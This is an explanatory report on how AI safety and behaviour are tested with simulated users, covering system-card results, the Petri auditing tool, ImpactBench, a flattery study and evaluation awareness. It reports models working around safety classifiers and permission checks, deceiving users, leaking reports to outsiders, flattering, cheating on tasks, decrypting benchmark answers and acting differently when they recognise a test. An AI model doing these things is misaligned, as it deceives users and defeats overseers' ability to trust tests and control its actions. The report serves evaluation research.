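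None of the four sets detected when the simulated user favoured one agent by excusing its errors, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Such a user can sound human and pursue the right goal in every conversation, so a tester can find the fault only by comparing how the user treats different agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults. But the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, so the measures might still miss a fault the team didn't think of.

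## Safety tests in which a model plays the user

Most of the tests described so far measure whether an agent finishes a job. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety test as one that measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. The definition covers harmful requests as well as innocent questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as what the right dose of a drug is.

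A single prompt is enough to test whether a model refuses a plainly harmful request. Testers can send thousands of prompts in several languages, and add sensitive but harmless questions to catch a model that refuses everything. But people with bad intentions don't always reveal them in the first message, and someone in distress may mention it only after several replies. A model may also refuse a request and then give in when the user asks again. To find these failures, developers run whole conversations, usually with another model playing the user.

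### Both formats in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results in both formats. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has since upgraded the model (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the September card explains in detail how the tests work.

The main single-prompt test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail.

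Anthropic also tests political even-handedness with single prompts, using 1,350 pairs that take opposing sides. A conversation would make the two sides harder to compare, because a simulated user might argue one better than the other.

Anthropic's policy experts describe the simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. The tested model passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The test of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive aim, and the model fails if it helps with even part of the harmful task.

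Three areas have scores for both single prompts and conversations. The table gives the share of single-prompt responses that were harmless and the share of conversations that passed, with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service.

| Area | Single prompt, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | Single prompt, claude.ai | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
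| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 100% | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 99.98% | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% (±5) | 100% | 88% (±6) |

A conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but this explains little of the gap in the first row. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being harmless, a conversation with ten replies would pass 93% of the time. It would take about 73 replies to bring the rate down to 60%.

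The conversations must therefore be harder or the grading stricter, and there is some evidence for both. The simulated users have tactics and can respond to a refusal, which a single prompt can't do. The graders also use a separate rubric for each area, so even conversation scores aren't comparable across areas. In the self-harm conversations, Anthropic's experts found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, though always in replies that discouraged it and directed the user to human support. A grader that checks only whether a reply made harm easier might pass these replies.

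Single-prompt scores this close to 100% also barely separate the models. Of the five models tested on self-harm without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest single-prompt score (99.67%) and the lowest conversation score (54%). Claude Opus 5 had the highest conversation score (69%). The margins of error overlap, so the order in conversations is uncertain, but every model failed far more often in conversations than its single-prompt score suggested.

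The claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's self-harm score in conversations by 34 points, to 94%. That increase is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the five models when tested without the prompt. A company that builds its own product on the model starts without those instructions, so the 94% doesn't apply to its product. The scores with and without the prompt both exclude the effect of safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as real-time monitoring.

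Policy experts also read the transcripts, and their review is the only multi-turn test for disordered eating. Across the policy areas, they found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A single-prompt test can't reveal the second problem, because the model has no earlier limit to relax.

In a test of influence campaigns run by agents, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated and partly because the test seems to have become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models.

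### How Petri searches for bad behaviour

In the system card's conversations, experts decide in advance what the simulated user will try. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, leaves much more to the model that plays the user. An invented example based on Dana's shop shows how it works:

1. **A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences.** The tested model is a support agent. While handling a refund, it finds a message in which a manager tells staff to reject valid claims. The researcher wants to know whether it obeys, tells the customer or reports the manager.
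2. **An auditing model sets up the scene.** It writes the shop's instructions to the agent, decides which tools the agent has and sends Dana's first message.
3. **The auditing model plays everyone and everything else.** When the agent looks up the order, no database exists, so the auditing model invents the record and places the manager's message in it. It then writes Dana's next message in response to what the agent does. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something different.
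4. **A judging model reads the transcript.** It scores the agent on a list of traits, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. Researchers can then start with the transcripts that have the most worrying scores.

Inventing records makes new scenarios quick to write, because nobody has to build a database, which τ-bench requires. But an invented record may contradict an earlier one, and the judging model has no correct final state to check against.

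For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users more often. Anthropic designed the test and one of its models scored near the top, so a repeat by another organisation would be stronger evidence.

In some scenarios, the model discovered apparent wrongdoing at a company. Some models tried to report it to outsiders even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to be responding to the kind of story they were in rather than to the amount of harm done. Researchers who tested only serious crimes might have concluded that the models were weighing the harm.

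A second version, released in January 2026, added 70 new scenarios and a realism check. In this check, another model rates the auditing model's next move and sends it back for revision if it looks artificial.

### Finding a behaviour is not the same as measuring its frequency

Suppose the shop's agent hides the manager's instruction from Dana in 30 of 100 audited conversations. This shows that the agent can deceive a customer, but the researchers chose the situation because it might lead to deception. As with the stress tests of impatient customers, the rate in real use depends on how common the situation is. If such an instruction appeared in one of every 50,000 real conversations, and the agent behaved the same way, it would deceive the customer in about six conversations per million.

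The auditing model also searches for messages that lead to bad behaviour rather than sampling what customers write, so a better auditing model may find more bad behaviour in the same agent. If the agent behaves well in all 100 conversations, its true failure rate in that situation is probably below 3%, but the test doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to describe.

An audit can compare models even if no one knows how common its situations are in real use, as long as each model faces the same situations and the auditing model presses each one equally hard. Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit before each release, and found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5.

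Developers need records of use to estimate how often a model misbehaves. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or had started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored model outputs.

That percentage depends on whether one case means a single output or a whole task. A long coding task can take hundreds of outputs. If each output has a 0.01% chance of showing such behaviour, it will occur in about 2% of tasks that take 200 outputs. The monitoring also counts only the behaviour it detects, and Anthropic's staff may use the model differently from its customers. Still, it measures how often the behaviour occurs in actual work, which an audit can't do however many conversations it runs.

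### ImpactBench: the same simulated user for every model

A chatbot can cause harm even when the user requests nothing forbidden, for example by making a lonely person more dependent on it or by doing a student's thinking for them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) tests for 809 behaviours drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 are harmful, such as undermining users' other relationships.

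For each behaviour, a model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, which gave 4,854 scenarios. The researchers ran each one once with each of ten models, for 48,540 conversations of at most six turns each.

To choose the simulated user, the researchers tried six models in ten scenarios each. Five experts from the team rated how realistic each simulated user was, without knowing which model was playing it. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, at 0.42 standard deviations above the average, and Grok 4.3 came second, at 0.04. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user for every tested model, with the same prompts and settings.

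Using the same user model for every tested model ensures that none gets an easier one. But ten conversations per candidate is a small sample, and the experts judged whether messages seemed plausible, not how closely they matched those of real users. The tests with emotional customers showed that a different user model can change which agent ranks first.

The simulated user also has goals for particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the tested model to choose between a design course and a programming course, and at turn three might add pressure by mentioning that enrolment closes soon. The tested model should keep inviting the learner to weigh the options. The user model decides how to phrase the pressure and otherwise responds to what the tested model writes.

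The team tested several parts of this design:

- **Goals for particular turns:** These made repeated conversations more consistent. A model checked whether each conversation had covered its scenario's objectives, and pairs of repeats disagreed 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% without the goals.
- **Telling the user model to provoke failures:** This raised the share of failures found from 35.9% to 39.8%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 points, so the effect could be zero.
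- **Adding typing errors:** This changed the share of failures by −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 1.4. Sloppier typing may make a message look more human, but it had no clear effect on how the models behaved.
- **Realism and pressure:** Ten internal experts found 81% of 86 sampled conversations somewhat or very realistic. They also judged that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model.

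Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. The simulated users were persistent and had a hidden aim of making the model fail, so these rates don't mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful.

The models also differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviours than in showing desirable ones. GPT-5.6 Terra showed desirable behaviours in 75.1% of conversations and avoided harmful ones in 68.4%, compared with 59.2% and 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Measuring only desirable behaviours would have made the two models seem much more alike.

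In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra about a job offer in another city. Terra first offered a way to compare the options, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user questioned this, Terra wrote that it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A grader who read only the first or last reply would have missed the failure.

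GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations. It judged 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. Outside experts reviewed a sample, and their majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. On four behaviours that several experts assessed, pairs of experts gave the same answer only 44% to 73% of the time, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases where the right answer is debatable.

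The ten tested models included the user model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. Sonnet therefore had some conversations with itself, and Luna graded its own replies. Luna and its sibling Terra had the two highest scores on both kinds of behaviour. Those scores may be accurate, but judging the same transcripts with another company's model would help to rule out Luna's bias towards itself and Terra.

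Six turns are enough to show whether a model gives in to pressure, but too few to show dependence developing over weeks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that several widely reported harms developed over many conversations. ImpactBench can detect a reply that encourages dependence, but it cannot show whether anyone becomes dependent.

### Flattery with real and simulated users

Flattery is hard to test with a simulated user because it depends on how the user responds. A person who enjoys praise may invite more of it, while another may find it irritating and change the subject. In *PRISM-X* (May 2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment with people and with simulated versions of them.

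The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama
- a version of Llama with a description of the person in its prompt
- a version trained on many people's earlier ratings
- a version trained on those ratings and adapted to the individual

The participants discussed a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. After at least two minutes of conversation on each topic, they rated and ranked the models. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile from the earlier study, and went through the same steps.

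People preferred the two versions trained on ratings, and adapting the model to the individual added little. These versions were also more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A developer who chose between models by users' ratings after a short chat could therefore end up with a more flattering one.

The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as people did, but their judgements matched a given person's far less well than that person's repeated judgements matched each other. The simulated participants were also too similar to one another, discussed different topics from people and were more strongly influenced by a model's position on the screen. Their back-and-forth with the models over several turns also differed from people's.

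This last difference is the most serious one for flattery and relationship-seeking. If a simulated user rewards praise differently than a person would, the tested model may become more or less flattering over the conversation than it would with real users. An accurate ranking of models can't correct for this, because it doesn't show how the trait develops.

Simulated users can still help find flattering replies, but testers need conversations with people to measure how flattery grows or fades. A cheaper option is a fixed-history test, which uses a real conversation up to the point where the user seeks approval. Either way, the grader needs a standard for flattery that doesn't depend on whether the user liked the reply.

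Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only user model and mostly small Llama models as the chatbots. Simulators trained on real chats might react more like people, but a tester would have to check whether this holds for flattery specifically.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A simulated user can reveal the test by being too patient or too articulate, and so can an invented company with inconsistent records. Models can also recognise tests that use single prompts or solo tasks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases without a simulated user in which the model was searching the web for obscure facts, identified the question as part of a benchmark and decrypted the answers.

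Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests.

Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Scores rose substantially when it was correctly told what the test measured, and fell substantially when this information was wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning that it would respect in real use.

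A small experiment with Anthropic's models found a large effect in the other direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave agents a task they could cheat on by taking a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

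The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from one task. They may also be consistent with OpenAI's findings, because the added line said what the benchmark was measuring, not just that it was a benchmark. If the effect holds up, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test would be weak evidence about how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activity as well as in what it writes. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for version 5.2 reports how often recognising a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices. A model with tools for reading the tested model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect recognition to a concrete choice.

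| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

As cheema points out, the percentages don't show whether recognizing a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model might refuse a request because it suspects a test, or go along with it because it thinks nobody real can be hurt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

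None of these studies compares how often the same model recognises the same task as a test with a single prompt and with a simulated user, so it is unclear which format is easier to recognise. A conversation contains more clues, but a model may need only one to recognise a famous benchmark question.

One remedy is to make the details more realistic, as Petri's second version attempted to do, but a scenario that convinces a human reviewer or another model may not convince the model being tested. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more direct because it measures the difference in behaviour whatever its cause. OpenAI has started to track this difference, but outside testers usually can't because they don't have records of real use.
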